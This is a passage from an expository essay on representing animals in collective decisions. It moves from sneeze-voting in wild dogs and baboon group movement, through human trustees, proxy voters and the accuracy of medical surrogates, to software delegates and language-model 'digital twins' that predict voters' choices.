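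Before a resting pack of African wild dogs moves off, it usually holds a rally, in which the dogs greet, run side by side and crowd together. Walker and colleagues recorded 68 rallies among five packs in Botswana, and the pack left after 28 of them. The successful rallies contained an average of 7.5 sneezes and the failed ones 1.2. Three sneezes were always enough for the pack to leave when a high-ranking dog had started the rally, but if a lower-ranking dog had started it, the pack was certain to leave only after ten.

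The researchers couldn't see which dogs sneezed because the bush was too thick, so one excited dog may have produced several of the ten sneezes. They knew of only 17 rallies started by high-ranking dogs, and they counted the dominant pair's pups as high-ranking because pups eat first. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the dogs may reach agreement in some other way and then sneeze to clear their noses for the hunt. Sneezes therefore predict departures well but may not cause them.

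In *Shared Decision-Making Drives Collective Movement in Wild Baboons* (2015), Ariana Strandburg-Peshkin and colleagues put GPS collars on 25 members of a troop of olive baboons in Kenya and recorded each animal's position every second. They looked for moments when one baboon walked away from another, which then either followed or stayed put until the first came back. High-ranking baboons attracted no more followers than the rest. Baboons were most likely to follow when several others had set off in the same direction. If two parties set off in different directions, the others walked between them when the angle between the two directions was less than about 90 degrees, and chose one party when it was larger. *The Social Relevance of Numbers* describes how the chance of joining a party rose in an S-shaped curve as its lead in numbers grew.

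*Compromise or choose*, a study of wild guineafowl, explains both compromising and choosing with a model in which group decisions emerge from how individuals react to each other's movements. Few ballots allow the equivalent of walking between two parties, which can take the group somewhere neither party proposed.

Baboons follow some group members more than others. *Both Nearest Neighbours and Long-term Affiliates Predict Individual Locations During Collective Movement* reports that the positions of four to six neighbours best predicted where a baboon would go, but that over periods longer than ten minutes, the positions of its regular companions were the best predictor. A dozen baboons heading north may therefore reflect only two or three independent decisions, with the other baboons following.

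### How close this is to voting

Among the dogs and baboons, as in an election, many members can add to a count, and the count can override the highest-ranking individual. These animals also meet most of the requirements for voting by ballot. They know the options because they can see them or have been there, and they communicate a choice by calling or walking.

Participants may not know that their signals affect the outcome, but this matters less than it does with a ballot. When a baboon walks north, that is evidence that it wants to go north, whether or not it means to sway the others.

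The main difference from choosing next year's water level is that these animals choose among options that are present, with immediate consequences. Wild dogs decide whether to get up now, and scout bees have been inside the boxes they are choosing between. These groups also need no enforcement, because a baboon on its own is easy prey, which gives the minority a strong reason to go along. The resident and the duck have no such reason to stay together, so whichever of them loses will not follow the other.

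### When sharing a decision costs less than following a leader

In *Group Decision-Making in Animals* (2003), Larissa Conradt and Tim Roper modelled what animals lose by staying together. Each member has a best time to change activity, and is worse off if the group changes earlier or later. Suppose that five ducks would like to leave a pond after 10, 20, 30, 50 and 90 minutes, and that every minute early or late is equally bad for each of them.

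| Group leaves after | 10 min | 20 min | 30 min | 50 min | 90 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total minutes early or late | 150 | 120 | 110 | 130 | 250 |

If the ducks leave as soon as three of the five are ready, they go after 30 minutes, which minimizes the total time by which they miss their own best moments to leave. With a leader that always left at its own best moment, that total would average 152 minutes if every duck were equally likely to lead, and would be 250 minutes if the most patient duck led. Conradt and Roper concluded that shared decisions do better mainly because they are less extreme, and less because every member has some influence.

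The best quorum depends on how bad it is to leave early compared with leaving late, so it is not always half. If leaving a minute early does harm e and leaving a minute late does harm l, the total harm is lowest when the group goes as soon as at least a share e/(e + l) of its members are ready. If leaving early is twice as bad as leaving late, the ducks should wait for two thirds of the group, which in a group of five means waiting for the fourth duck. The total harm is then 170, compared with 190 if they left when the third was ready.

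A leader may know something the others don't, such as when the tide will turn. Suppose the same moment is best for all the ducks, but each misjudges it independently. With nine equally accurate ducks, the median guess has a typical error about 0.41 times that of a single duck, so a leader has to be about two and a half times as accurate as the others to beat the median. With 100 ducks, it has to be about eight times as accurate. This agrees with Conradt and Roper's finding that members should accept a better-informed leader only when the group is small and the leader knows far more. The median's advantage shrinks if the ducks copy each other's guesses, as the baboons' habits suggest they might.

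### Private domains and exit

The simplest way to use an animal's choices is to let them settle whatever mainly affects that animal. A duck can choose its own nest site without anyone having to combine its choice with others'. The town could extend this to the water level by building low banks across the wetland and keeping the water at a different height in each part. Each duck could then choose the level it prefers, and the town would not have to set one level for the whole wetland.

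Amartya Sen proved in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970) that such rights can clash even between people who mean well. Suppose the town has one spare pump, which could go in Ann's garden, in Ben's or nowhere. Ann has the right to refuse it for her garden, and Ben has the right to claim it for his. Ann would most like it to go nowhere, but would rather have it herself than let Ben run it all night. Ben would most like Ann to have it, then himself, then nobody. Ann's right rules out her garden, and Ben's right rules out nowhere. Both prefer Ann's garden to Ben's, so a rule that follows unanimous preferences rules out Ben's garden too, leaving no option.

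The clash arises because Ann and Ben care about what happens in each other's gardens. A duck presumably has no preferences about what the resident does in the shed, so giving it private rights is less likely to cause this clash. The harder problem is that other agents' choices can always affect the duck's domain. If the resident drains the neighbouring field, the water level in the duck's part may fall.

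An agent that can't change a decision may still be able to leave. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout argued that people reveal which local taxes and services they want by moving to the town that offers them. His argument assumes that there are many towns, that people know what each offers, and that they can move easily. These assumptions fail for a duck with only one wetland within reach. Leaving also puts pressure on those in charge only if they want the others to stay. Losing its ducks would hurt a town that earns money from birdwatchers, but it would suit a resident who wants to build on the wetland.

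Most farmed animals can't leave human society. In *Political Animals*, a summary of their book *Animals and the Right to Politics*, Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that little land is free of people, that wild animals already have a claim to it, and that domesticated animals have lost much of what their ancestors knew about living without humans. They conclude that these animals must, for now, have a say in the societies they live in.

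### Taking part in person

Donaldson (2020), in *Animal Agora*, argues that domesticated animals should themselves help shape the societies they share with humans, and that it isn't enough for humans to consider their interests. She explores two ways to do this. Humans could respond more to what animals express in their existing roles and relationships, or they could free animals into public spaces that animals and humans can reshape together through unpredictable encounters. She calls such a space an agora, after the marketplace where ancient Greeks met to discuss public affairs.

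Janneke Vink objects, in Donaldson, Vink and Gagnon's *Realizing Interspecies Democracy* (2021), that animals typically can't survey the interests at stake, picture the alternatives or foresee the consequences. She compares treating a dog's choice of walk as a qualification for politics to admitting someone to law school for being a great cook. Donaldson replies that whether an act is political depends on who holds power. Refusing to give up a seat on a bus is usually a private matter, but it was political when Rosa Parks did it in Montgomery in 1955. The example shows that choosing a seat, a meal or a route can be political, but it does less to answer Vink's objection, because Parks understood the system she was defying.

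Powell (2025), in *Multispecies Democracy and the Difference Human Difference Makes*, adds that anyone who governs must be able to give reasons and demand them from others, and that no animal can do this. That seems right about passing laws or holding a mayor to account. But a cow doesn't need to justify wanting to be in a different field, and there is no obvious reason she shouldn't choose which field she is in.

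VINE, a sanctuary for formerly farmed animals in Vermont, comes fairly close to Donaldson's proposal. It had more than 600 animals of about 18 species on 100 acres when eight researchers spent four days there in April 2018. In *Animal Agency in Community*, Blattner, Donaldson and Wilcox describe animals choosing their own places. Two chickens that had recovered from illness refused to leave the infirmary and now live there with three others. A group of ducks took over a coop meant for roosters. Muscovy ducks can leave the sanctuary and come back as they please.

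Some of the animals' choices have changed how humans run the place. A gate separates the upper pasture from a lower area that cows share with much smaller animals, and many of the cows can change sides by standing at the gate until someone opens it. Staff usually encourage frail cows to live in the lower area, but they let one join the upper herd because she kept showing that she wanted to. After seeing how the birds responded to their daily health check, staff also began handling them as they leave the coop instead of approaching them in the open.

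Humans still overrule the animals when they think the stakes are high. A rooster named Baldy tries hard to stay out at night, but staff shut him in because he is careless about predators. Most males arrive at least partly neutered, and staff sometimes sterilise others as a last resort. When the number of roosters grew and some began to bully the rest, staff took in 90 hens, and the bullying subsided almost overnight. Blattner and colleagues credit the hens, who preferred the gentler roosters, but the staff had identified the problem and chosen the remedy.

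The study relies partly on anecdotes from people who live or work at VINE and makes no systematic comparison with other sanctuaries, and one of its authors devised the proposal. It is reasonable evidence that animals can settle many everyday matters when people pay attention to them, but it can't show how much better off they are as a result.

### Large, distant and untried options

Donaldson and Kymlicka don't expect the agora to replace politics on a larger scale, and they limit it to domesticated animals. A wild duck in a town is what they call a liminal animal, one that shares a territory with humans but not a society. In their scheme, it has a right to live there and use the place, and the town may not simply build roads or block waterways in ways that endanger it. That right would be a serious obstacle to draining the wetland, but the duck can't invoke it, so a human would have to do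 it on the duck's behalf.

Animals can sometimes judge a new way of life by living it. In an interview with Meijer in *Doing Politics with Animals*, Donaldson gives the example of a troop of olive baboons whose most domineering males died of tuberculosis. The survivors became more tolerant and cooperative, and the troop stayed that way after they had all died, because males who joined from elsewhere picked up its habits. Donaldson says that the baboons judged the alternatives through experience and acted on that judgment. If so, they chose to keep a change that an accident had brought about, though there is no sign that they could have proposed it.

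People can arrange such experiences on purpose, and Donaldson and Kymlicka favour "experiments in living". The town could flood one half of the wetland seasonally for three years, leave the other half alone, and promise in advance to extend whichever regime attracts more nesting ducks. Because of that promise, the ducks' choice would settle the matter, unlike in a laboratory choice test. But ducks that nest in a place because other ducks are there would add little evidence about which regime is better, and three years would not show what happens once the channels silt up. It would also be unsafe to try anything that can't be undone.

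Whoever runs the trial also decides which options are in it. Suppose most ducks in a flock prefer pond A to B, most prefer B to C, and most prefer C to A. A warden who opens two ponds at a time, then pits the winner against the third, can get any result by choosing the order. Starting with A and B leads to C, starting with B and C leads to A, and starting with C and A leads to B. An even simpler way to control the result is to leave an option out. If the town tests only draining and seasonal flooding, it will find that the ducks prefer seasonal flooding, but not that they would rather it left the wetland alone.

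## Human trustees and proxy voters

People already act for infants, patients in comas and clients in court, and several political philosophers want someone to do the same for animals when governments make decisions that affect them. For example, when a town decides which options its ducks can try, the ducks' representative could insist on including one that the town would rather leave out.

### Two standards for a representative

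A delegate acts as the people represented would choose, while a trustee acts on his or her own judgment of what is good for them. Edmund Burke, the best-known defender of trustees, warned the voters of Bristol in 1774 that he would go against their opinions if he thought the good of the whole country required it. He did so in 1778 over trade with Ireland. He became so unpopular in Bristol that he had no chance of re-election there in 1780, as Vink recounts.

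Doctors use a similar pair of standards for patients who can't decide for themselves. Under substituted judgment, a relative who has to say whether a comatose patient should have dialysis tries to work out what the patient would have decided. Under the best-interests standard, the relative asks what would be good for the patient. Most US states tell relatives to use substituted judgment, according to Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007), in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*

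Vink illustrates the difference with a nature park that closes to dogs after a fatal canine disease breaks out there. Dogs used to walking there every day still pull towards the gate. A delegate who only passed on that preference would campaign to reopen the park, and some of the dogs would die. Vink therefore wants animals to have trustees, who would rely mainly on evidence about the animals' welfare and secondarily on their preferences, while still counting a dog's disappointment as a harm. Vink thinks people who use tanning beds are different because they generally know about the risk of skin cancer and have accepted it.

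A more careful delegate would follow the dogs' extrapolated preference, meaning what they would choose if they knew about the disease, and would also keep the park shut. The two standards still conflict when better information would not change an animal's choice. Baldy, the rooster at the VINE sanctuary who tries to stay out at night, might accept some danger from predators even if he understood it. A trustee would shut him in anyway, while a delegate would have to find out how much danger he would accept, and nobody knows how to do that.

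The political theorist Hanna Pitkin doubted that a trustee can represent someone who can neither judge nor instruct. In her view, parents who look after a child take care of it rather than represent it. Joel Feinberg replied that lawyers and trustees routinely represent small children who can't give instructions. Gregory Kavka and Virginia Warren, writing about future generations, added that a representative must at least be able to make better than random judgments about what is good for those represented. People can meet that condition for ducks, but it is a weak requirement for someone with a vote.

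### Who would speak for the duck

The philosopher Ioan-Radu Motoarcă proposed in 2024 that people should cast votes on animals' behalf. Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan (2024), who criticise the scheme in *Representing Animals*, describe a politically neutral committee, agreed on by the parties, that would include scientists. It would vote on matters that plainly affect animals, such as cage sizes, but not on bankruptcy law or corruption. In a post on OUPblog, Motoarcă says the animals' votes would go to a candidate who promised, for example, a minimum amount of food for rabbits and subsidies for sheds for horses and cows.

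Andrew Dobson proposed in 1996 that parliaments should include proxies for animals and future generations. He thought it too risky to draw the proxies' electorate at random from the public, because ordinary citizens might favour themselves. He wanted a "sustainability lobby" of people already committed to the future to elect them instead, though he admitted that this lobby is hard to define. According to Saward (2006), in *Representation*, the proxies for animals would also debate which animals to represent and how much each should count.

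Robert Goodin proposed in 1996 that ordinary people take nature's interests to heart and vote with them in mind, so that their own interests would "encapsulate" nature's. This would require no new office. James Mill had used the same idea to deny women the vote, and Goodin conceded that it is a form of representation "we have historically learned to loathe". He accepted it for nature because he saw no other way to bring nature's interests into politics. Vink replies that Goodin had not looked for alternatives. Alasdair Cochrane, for example, wants legislatures to include dedicated representatives to bring animals' interests into debates about the public good.

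Vink's own starting point is a right to consideration. Governments would have a duty to consider the interests of every sentient animal on their territory, whether or not voters cared. A red knot, a shorebird that migrates from Norway to Portugal, would have this right in each country while it was there. Animals could have this right without separate representatives, provided something forced existing politicians to respect it.

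| Proposal | Who chooses the representative | What the representative decides | Who can remove the representative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motoarcă's proxy voters | The parties, by agreement | A short list of matters that plainly affect animals | Humans, at re-election |
| Dobson's proxies | The sustainability lobby | How much each kind of animal counts, and how to vote in parliament | The lobby, at the next election |
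| Goodin's encapsulated interests | Nobody, since voters themselves keep nature in mind | Whatever they vote on | Nobody |
| Vink's right to consideration | Nobody, since the duty falls on existing officials | Whatever those officials already decide | The humans who elect or appoint them |

The last column of the table contains no animals. Vink's proposal depends least on goodwill because it creates a duty, but somebody still has to enforce it.

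### How many votes

A designer who gives animals their own representatives must also decide how much power to give them. In the Netherlands in 2010, equal representation per head would have given animals about 145 of the 150 seats in the House of Representatives, based on Senator Niko Koffeman's figure of 500 million suffering animals and a human population of about 16.6 million. Vink rejects this result partly because human voters contribute considered opinions and plans as well as interests.

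The philosopher Kristian Skagen Ekeli proposed giving representatives of future people 5% of seats, or about eight in a chamber of 150. If the eight voted together, they would change the result only when between 68 and 75 of the other 142 members were in favour. Ekeli considered the number of seats less important than having somebody make the arguments. Vink objects that having representatives whom the majority can always ignore does not guarantee consideration, and that nobody has justified 5% rather than 50%.

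Giving animals' trustees seats also gives them a vote on matters that don't concern animals. A duck has no view on the retirement age, so a trustee who votes on it is just a citizen with an extra vote. Limiting trustees to matters that affect animals avoids this, but someone then has to decide which matters those are, and the effects can be indirect. For example, closing the town library affects ducks only if the money saved pays for new sluices.

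A veto raises the same question and also gives the trustees the final decision. Tine Stein proposed an ecological council that could suspend legislation but not cancel it. That seems to suit the wetland better, because a year's delay would give the town time to find out what the ducks do in a flooded field, and the residents would still make the final decision.

### Parties and animal lawyers in practice

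In 2006 the Dutch Party for the Animals became the first party of its kind to enter a national parliament. By 2010 it had two of the 150 seats in the House and one of the 75 in the Senate, held by Koffeman. That year the government planned to appoint 500 "animal cops" while cutting 19 million euros from the agencies that enforced welfare rules on farms. Koffeman asked the prime minister, Mark Rutte, whether the new officers would protect only cats and dogs. Rutte replied, "I am prime minister of all animals", and a colleague made a joke. Koffeman had put farm animals on the agenda, but the debate soon moved on without an answer to his question.

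The party came closer to changing the law in 2011, when the House passed its bill to ban slaughter without stunning, but the Senate rejected it the following year. The ban would have affected some Jewish and Muslim butchers and left most Dutch meat production unchanged. Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan expect that, in general, elected representatives of animals would share the majority's prejudices, and so would act against minority practices such as ritual slaughter or eating dogs while tolerating equal harm to pigs and cows.

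Such a party is a delegate of the people who vote for it. If those voters stopped caring about chickens, the party would have to drop the issue or lose its seats.

From 1992 the canton of Zurich had something closer to a guardian, a lawyer who represented animals in criminal cruelty cases. In March 2010 about 70% of Swiss voters rejected a proposal to require such a lawyer in every canton, and Zurich abolished its own post at the end of that year. Although the office only helped enforce laws that humans had already passed, it still depended on human support.

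These cases provide little evidence about how proxy votes would work, because neither the party nor the lawyer had a vote on animals' behalf that was independent of human voters.

### Do proxies add anything?

Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan argue that proxy votes are either redundant or dangerous. Motoarcă says that a proxy can track animals' interests because these are fairly straightforward compared with people's. If that is true, a country can write those interests into its constitution, and the proxies have nothing left to decide. If the proxies do have something to decide, the vote may go the wrong way, and it may be about things that should never depend on a vote, such as whether an animal may be made to suffer. Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan compare this to a deeply homophobic society holding a referendum on whether to criminalize same-sex relations, where supporters of the law could claim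 to be acting in gay people's own interest.

They also doubt that anyone could identify the right proxies. Portuguese bullfighters already claim to be the true representatives of bulls, and say that bulls feel excitement in the ring, not pain. Factory farmers and researchers who test products on animals could make similar claims. Parents may decide for a child because they know the child well and can usually be trusted to want what is best for it, but a committee the parties have chosen has no such bond with animals.

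Motoarcă anticipated the point about rights and largely accepts it, agreeing that fundamental rights should not depend on votes and that proxies would not guarantee them. But humans kill tens of billions of animals for food every year despite laws against cruelty, so Motoarcă considers a vote better than nothing and a step towards protection. A vote may also be easier to win than a ban on all harm to animals, because its supporters only have to argue that animals should have some say.

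The claim of redundancy is the weaker half of the objection, because an interest that is simple to state can be hard to apply. Every duck needs food and a dry nest, but a constitutional right to both would not settle how high the water should be in April. Someone would still have to choose the level, and the choice affects the duck.

Motoarcă's premise that animals' interests are easy to read is also doubtful, because scientists have argued for more than two decades about whether mink need to swim. A proxy cannot assume that an animal wants what is good for it either, since the turkeys with sore feet showed no preference for clean litter.

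The danger that a human majority might choose bad proxies is more serious, but constitutional rights do not avoid it entirely, because the same majority would have to pass the constitutional amendment. If it did, the rights could set a minimum that no vote could override, and proxies could vote on everything above it. Cordeiro-Rodrigues and Duan consider this arrangement but reply that corporations would still try to capture the proxies. That is a good reason to worry about who the proxies are, but not a reason to let people who don't have to consider the ducks at all set the water level.

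### Rulers and ruled

Sue Donaldson objects to any division of a population into those who govern and those who are governed for their own good. In an exchange she published with colleagues, she points out that men claimed to govern on behalf of women, the propertied on behalf of the poor, and empires on behalf of the people they colonised. She calls the reasoning behind these claims the "Capacity Contract", Stacy Clifford Simplican's term for the idea that some people may rule others because they have mental abilities the others lack. Its modern defenders admit that their predecessors were wrong about women and the poor, but insist that they now draw the line in the right place.

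Donaldson would instead change institutions until everyone can take part in some way, as in her proposed agora. She notes that the 2006 UN convention on disability attributes barriers to political participation to society, not to the person. She also cites the Nishnaabeg, an Indigenous people of North America, whose traditions give even young children an active role in political life.

Vink replies that the distinction describes a fact and does not imply that animals matter less. People can't discuss a policy with a duck, and calling its choice of path a political act does not change that. Vink thinks those who happen to have political abilities owe something to those who don't, and that the history of abusive guardians is a reason to build strong safeguards. Vink also argues that the worst guardians, such as Lenin and Mao, ruled adults who were able to govern themselves.

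The historical cases differ from the duck's because women and colonised peoples said that their rulers were wrong about them, and they governed competently once they had the chance. No change in institutions would enable a duck to read a drainage plan, so Vink is right on that question.

But Donaldson's history still matters, because the people who drew the line usually gained from it and were usually sure of their facts. This is a reason to be wary of applying the distinction to a whole person or species instead of to a particular decision. An adult with a severe cognitive disability may be unable to compare two candidates but able to say where they want to live. A trustee who decided both matters would take away a choice the person could make, just as a trustee who chose a duck's nest site would take away one the duck could make.

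### A representative whom nobody can dismiss

Elections let people choose representatives they trust and dismiss those who fail them, as Burke's voters could dismiss him. Ducks can't dismiss a trustee. Human politicians also share many of their voters' interests, since they pay the taxes and drink the water they vote on, whereas a duck's trustee doesn't live in the wetland and can overrule the duck. Vink concludes that animals are exceptionally exposed to abuse by their representatives, and works through the possible remedies.

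If the town elected the trustee, the resident who wants to build could vote but the duck could not. A trustee who wanted a second term would have a reason to please the residents. Ekeli suggested that representatives of future generations serve only one term. That removes the reason to please voters but, as Ekeli acknowledges, also leaves the representative accountable to nobody. Voters could also still elect someone who already shared their views about building.

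The town could instead restrict who may apply. It might favour vets and members of animal welfare groups, and count a conviction for cruelty against a candidate. Nobody has shown that these traits predict good representation, and a person who wanted the job for the wrong reasons could acquire some of them. Selecting for these traits may also favour one opinion about what is good for those represented. Ekeli raised this objection to Dobson's sustainability lobby. Environmentalists tend to think that preserving nature is best for future people, so a lobby of environmentalists would exclude anyone who thought that genetically modified crops would help them more. Similarly, a birdwatching club that chose the duck's trustee might prefer a wetland that attracted rare waders to one that suited ordinary ducks.

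If a board supervises the trustee and can dismiss them, someone has to make sure that the board cares about the animals. A court is more impartial, but it needs a rule to apply. Detailed instructions could not foresee every case, and an instruction simply to "represent animals" would require judges to decide political questions. Kimberly Smith and Dennis Thompson were content to rely on the trustee's conscience and sense of the role, along with public criticism. Vink considers these too weak without a sanction.

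A trustee for all animals also has to settle conflicts between them. Protecting foxes from hunters, for example, harms the rabbits that foxes eat. If one trustee weighs their interests privately, nobody else can tell whether the rabbits were considered fairly. Separate trustees for predators and prey would make the conflict visible, but the division would be pointless when both face the same threat, such as a developer who wants to build on the land where they live.

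Vink finds no arrangement that rules out abuse and concludes that political reform alone can't secure animals' right to consideration. But Vink is looking for something close to certainty, which is a very high standard. Courts can't guarantee that every child's guardian is good either, but they can remove a guardian who steals. A court could likewise dismiss a trustee who took money from the developer, without ruling on what is best for ducks. That would deter bribery but not laziness or indifference.

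Nonhumans can't assess the claims that people make on their behalf, but Brown notes in *Speaking for Nature* that other humans can. Saward favours publicly debating several rival accounts of nature's interests, because he thinks representatives always partly construct the interests they claim to find. The town could appoint two trustees with different backgrounds and require both to publish their evidence. A trustee who claimed that ducks don't mind draining would then have to explain why the ducks keep choosing the wet field. Brown warns, however, that trustees who claim to know nature's objective interests tend to treat every compromise as a failure, and that other people then come to see them as one more interest group.

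### How well people speak for each other

Even honest trustees may be wrong about what those they represent want. Researchers can measure how often this happens with human patients. They describe a medical situation to a patient who can still decide and ask which treatments the patient would want. They then ask the patient's surrogate, usually a close relative, to predict the answers.

Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler pooled 16 such studies in *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (2006). The studies covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, 151 situations and 19,526 pairs of answers. Most questions were about treatment needed to keep the patient alive. In one, the patient had been in a coma for months after a stroke and was unlikely to wake up. The question was whether doctors should try to restart the patient's heart if it stopped.

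*Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that surrogates correctly predicted patients' treatment preferences 68% of the time (95% confidence interval 63% to 72%). A coin toss would be right half the time on a yes-or-no question. Surrogates did worst when they had to imagine a mind unlike the one they knew. They were right only 58% of the time about treatment if the patient had dementia, compared with 79% for treatment in the patient's current state of health.

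Two other reviews report similar results. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* reports a median agreement of 71% (range 33% to 100%) across studies of patients imagining cognitive impairment. *Family decision making at end of life*, a review of 51 studies, finds that surrogates' accuracy was low to moderate, but better in more extreme situations and when surrogates had to choose an answer.

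Some of this accuracy arises because patients often give the same answers. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers: informed consent in hypothetical acute stroke scenarios* reports on 200 patient-surrogate pairs who answered questions about treatment for a hypothetical stroke. The table compares the surrogates with an imaginary guesser who knows nothing about the patient and always gives the most common answer.

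| Would the patient want... | Surrogates right | Guesser right |
|---|---|---|
| a clot-dissolving drug instead of no treatment? | 96% | 97.5% |
| a procedure to remove the clot instead of the drug? | 87% | 90.5% |
| to join a standard clinical trial instead of just taking the drug? | 74% | 78.5% |

The guesser wins every time. A statistic called kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement that chance alone would produce:

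kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the first question, 97.5% of patients and 97.5% of surrogates said yes, so chance alone would produce agreement in about 95.1% of pairs. The observed 96% gives a kappa of only 0.18, the highest of the study's four questions. The lowest was −0.02. Surrogates mostly knew what people in general want from stroke treatment and could say little about how their own patient differed.

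### Which way surrogates err

Surrogates err in different directions. In the stroke study, 43 of the 200 patients would have joined the standard trial, but surrogates predicted that only 27 would. In 2001, Angela Fagerlin and colleagues found a more general tendency for surrogates' predictions to resemble what the surrogates would want for themselves more closely than what the patients wanted.

Some surrogates try to do what is best for the patient rather than predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates gave more weight to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, five of the 26 experienced surrogates interviewed said they would not use a computer prediction of the patient's choice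 because they decided by best interests. Surrogates may therefore act as trustees even where the law requires them to act as delegates. Explicit instructions seem to help, since surrogates were more accurate when researchers told them to use substituted judgment.

Choosing one's own surrogate does not seem to help. Shalowitz and colleagues found that surrogates chosen by patients were no more accurate at predicting the patients' wishes than the next of kin whom the law would have appointed. Doctors were less accurate than either group in several studies.

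The evidence on prior discussion is mixed. The pooled studies showed no gain in accuracy from it, and *I Wish I Knew* reports that its main effect may be that fewer surrogates answer "I don't know". But two of the studies in the dementia review did find a gain. Daniel Sulmasy and colleagues studied 50 pairs in 1994 and found that surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were 29% more accurate on average, though they may simply have been closer to the patient. In a 1997 study of 60 pairs, surrogates who had listened to the patient discuss values with a researcher also did better. The pooled finding concerned one-off, informal conversations, so a guided discussion may well improve accuracy.

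Surrogates may also judge their own accuracy poorly. In a study of African American dialysis patients, patient and surrogate agreed on the goals of end-of-life care in only 35% of pairs, and the surrogates' confidence was only weakly related to whether they agreed with the patient. Shalowitz and colleagues add that accuracy may be lower in real decisions, when surrogates are stressed and grieving.

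Asking several surrogates would help if they made different mistakes. If three people were each right 68% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 76% of the time. But if all three tended to imagine themselves in the patient's place, they would often be wrong together, as would three human trustees who judged ducks' interests by imagining themselves as ducks.

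### Testing someone who speaks for a duck

Researchers can't repeat these studies with animals, because an animal can't say in advance what it would want, the way a patient can say what she would want in a coma. If a trustee decides for a duck in a drought, researchers have no answer from the duck to compare with the trustee's, and the duck can't tell anyone afterwards that the trustee got it wrong.

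Would-be trustees could be partly tested on choices that an animal can actually make. Before an experiment, they could write down which of two ponds the ducks will choose, or how heavy a door a mink will push to reach water, and the town could appoint those who predicted best. The test would have to include some surprising cases, because anyone can predict that ducks avoid foxes, just as the guesser could predict that stroke patients want the drug.

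Such a test would examine candidates only as delegates, and the patient studies have the same limit. A surrogate who refuses a treatment the patient would have accepted counts as wrong, even if refusing was better for the patient. The 68% figure therefore doesn't measure how well people judge someone else's interests, which is the task Vink would give to trustees. To measure this, researchers would need an independent way to assess how well the patient's or the duck's life went under each option.

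The ducks' trustee has an easier job in one respect than a relative deciding for a patient. The relative has to judge what one particular patient would want, so knowing what most people want is not enough. A water level affects every duck in the wetland, so a trustee who knows what most ducks need can choose well. But the relative has heard the patient talk over a lifetime, while the trustee has to rely on experiments and observation. No duck has ever had the chance to choose on the questions that most need a trustee, such as what the wetland should be like in thirty years.

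## Software delegates

A software delegate is a program that predicts an agent's preferences and votes or argues on the agent's behalf. Relatives who speak for a patient predict the patient's wishes correctly only about two thirds of the time, and few people have a relative who would attend every town meeting for them. A program can take part in every meeting and draw on more of a person's past choices than a relative would remember.

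Most software delegates work in four steps:

1. Collect evidence of what the agent prefers, such as past votes, choices between pairs of proposals or answers in an interview.
2. Fit a model to this evidence, or give the evidence to a language model as background.
3. Predict the agent's view of a new proposal.
4. Cast a vote that matches the prediction, or write an argument for it.

*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes such delegates for people who own shares through mutual funds. Fund managers usually cast these investors' votes. When the fund company Vanguard ran a pilot that let investors choose a voting policy, only 2% of those eligible took part. Under the proposal, a language model would estimate how likely each investor is to support a resolution, and the fund would add up these probabilities, weighting each by the investor's stake.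 The fund could instead round each probability to a yes or a no first, which can change the result. If three investors with equal stakes have a 60%, 60% and 10% chance of supporting a resolution, rounding gives two votes to one in favour, but the average support is only 43%.

### Absent voters

Committees and councils make many decisions with the same members, so a voting rule can give more weight to members who have lost earlier votes. In *Artificial Delegates Resolve Fairness Issues in Perpetual Voting with Partial Turnout*, Shah, Abels and colleagues (2025) used simulations to test how absences affect such rules and whether delegates help.

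Under one of these rules, Perpetual Consensus, every voter starts with a weight of 1, and the option whose supporters have the most total weight wins. Afterwards everyone gains 1, and the winner's supporters lose a total equal to the number of voters, split equally among them. If 10 of 20 voters supported the winner, each of them loses 2 and ends up 1 lower, while the other ten end up 1 higher. The rule treats an absent voter as having supported nothing, so a voter who misses the first five meetings returns with a weight of 6, even if she would have liked all five results.

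Shah and colleagues gave each absent voter their own delegate. They scored every option on five qualities, such as cost and feasibility, and assumed that a voter approves an option if a weighted sum of its scores exceeds a personal threshold. The delegate estimates the voter's weights and threshold from past ballots using logistic regression, which has the same S-shaped curve as the model of noisy choice in inverse reinforcement learning.

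The simulated group had 14 voters with similar tastes and a minority of six, who chose among five options in each of 50 rounds. Absences lengthened the longest run of rounds in which a voter got nothing she approved of. They also made influence less equal under Perpetual Consensus and under a related rule that favours voters who have won less often than the support for their views would justify. With delegates, both measures stayed close to their full-attendance values until voters missed more than half of the rounds, which left the delegates too few real ballots to learn from. Plain approval voting, in which the option with the most supporters wins each round, sometimes became fairer when people stayed away, probably because the minority could win when enough of the majority were missing.

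These results show that good delegates can repair the damage from missing ballots, but they are weak evidence that real delegates would be good. The simulated voters chose by the same kind of formula that the delegates were fitting, and their tastes never changed. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that real preferences change and may not follow a simple weighted sum. The third wetland agent's preferences don't follow one, because its view of a long flood depends on where the sluices are, and no single weight for flood length can capture that.

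### Digital twins

Researchers often call a software delegate built from one person's data a digital twin. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, tested the idea on 267 volunteers from Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The volunteers had made 8,719 choices between pairs drawn from 67 proposals in the programmes of the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. Gudiño-Rosero further trained (fine-tuned) six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and personal details such as their age, education and political leaning. The models then predicted the choices of the other half.

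The most accurate model, LLaMA-2 7B, was right 76.7% of the time, and the next three were right about 70% of the time. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better. The six generally beat a rule that assumes people always choose their own candidate's proposals. When left-wing volunteers chose between a proposal from Lula's programme and one that was not in it, the rule was right 71% of the time and every language model was right at least 80% of the time. The models were also right 65% to 77% of the time when both proposals came from the same programme, where the rule can't make a prediction.

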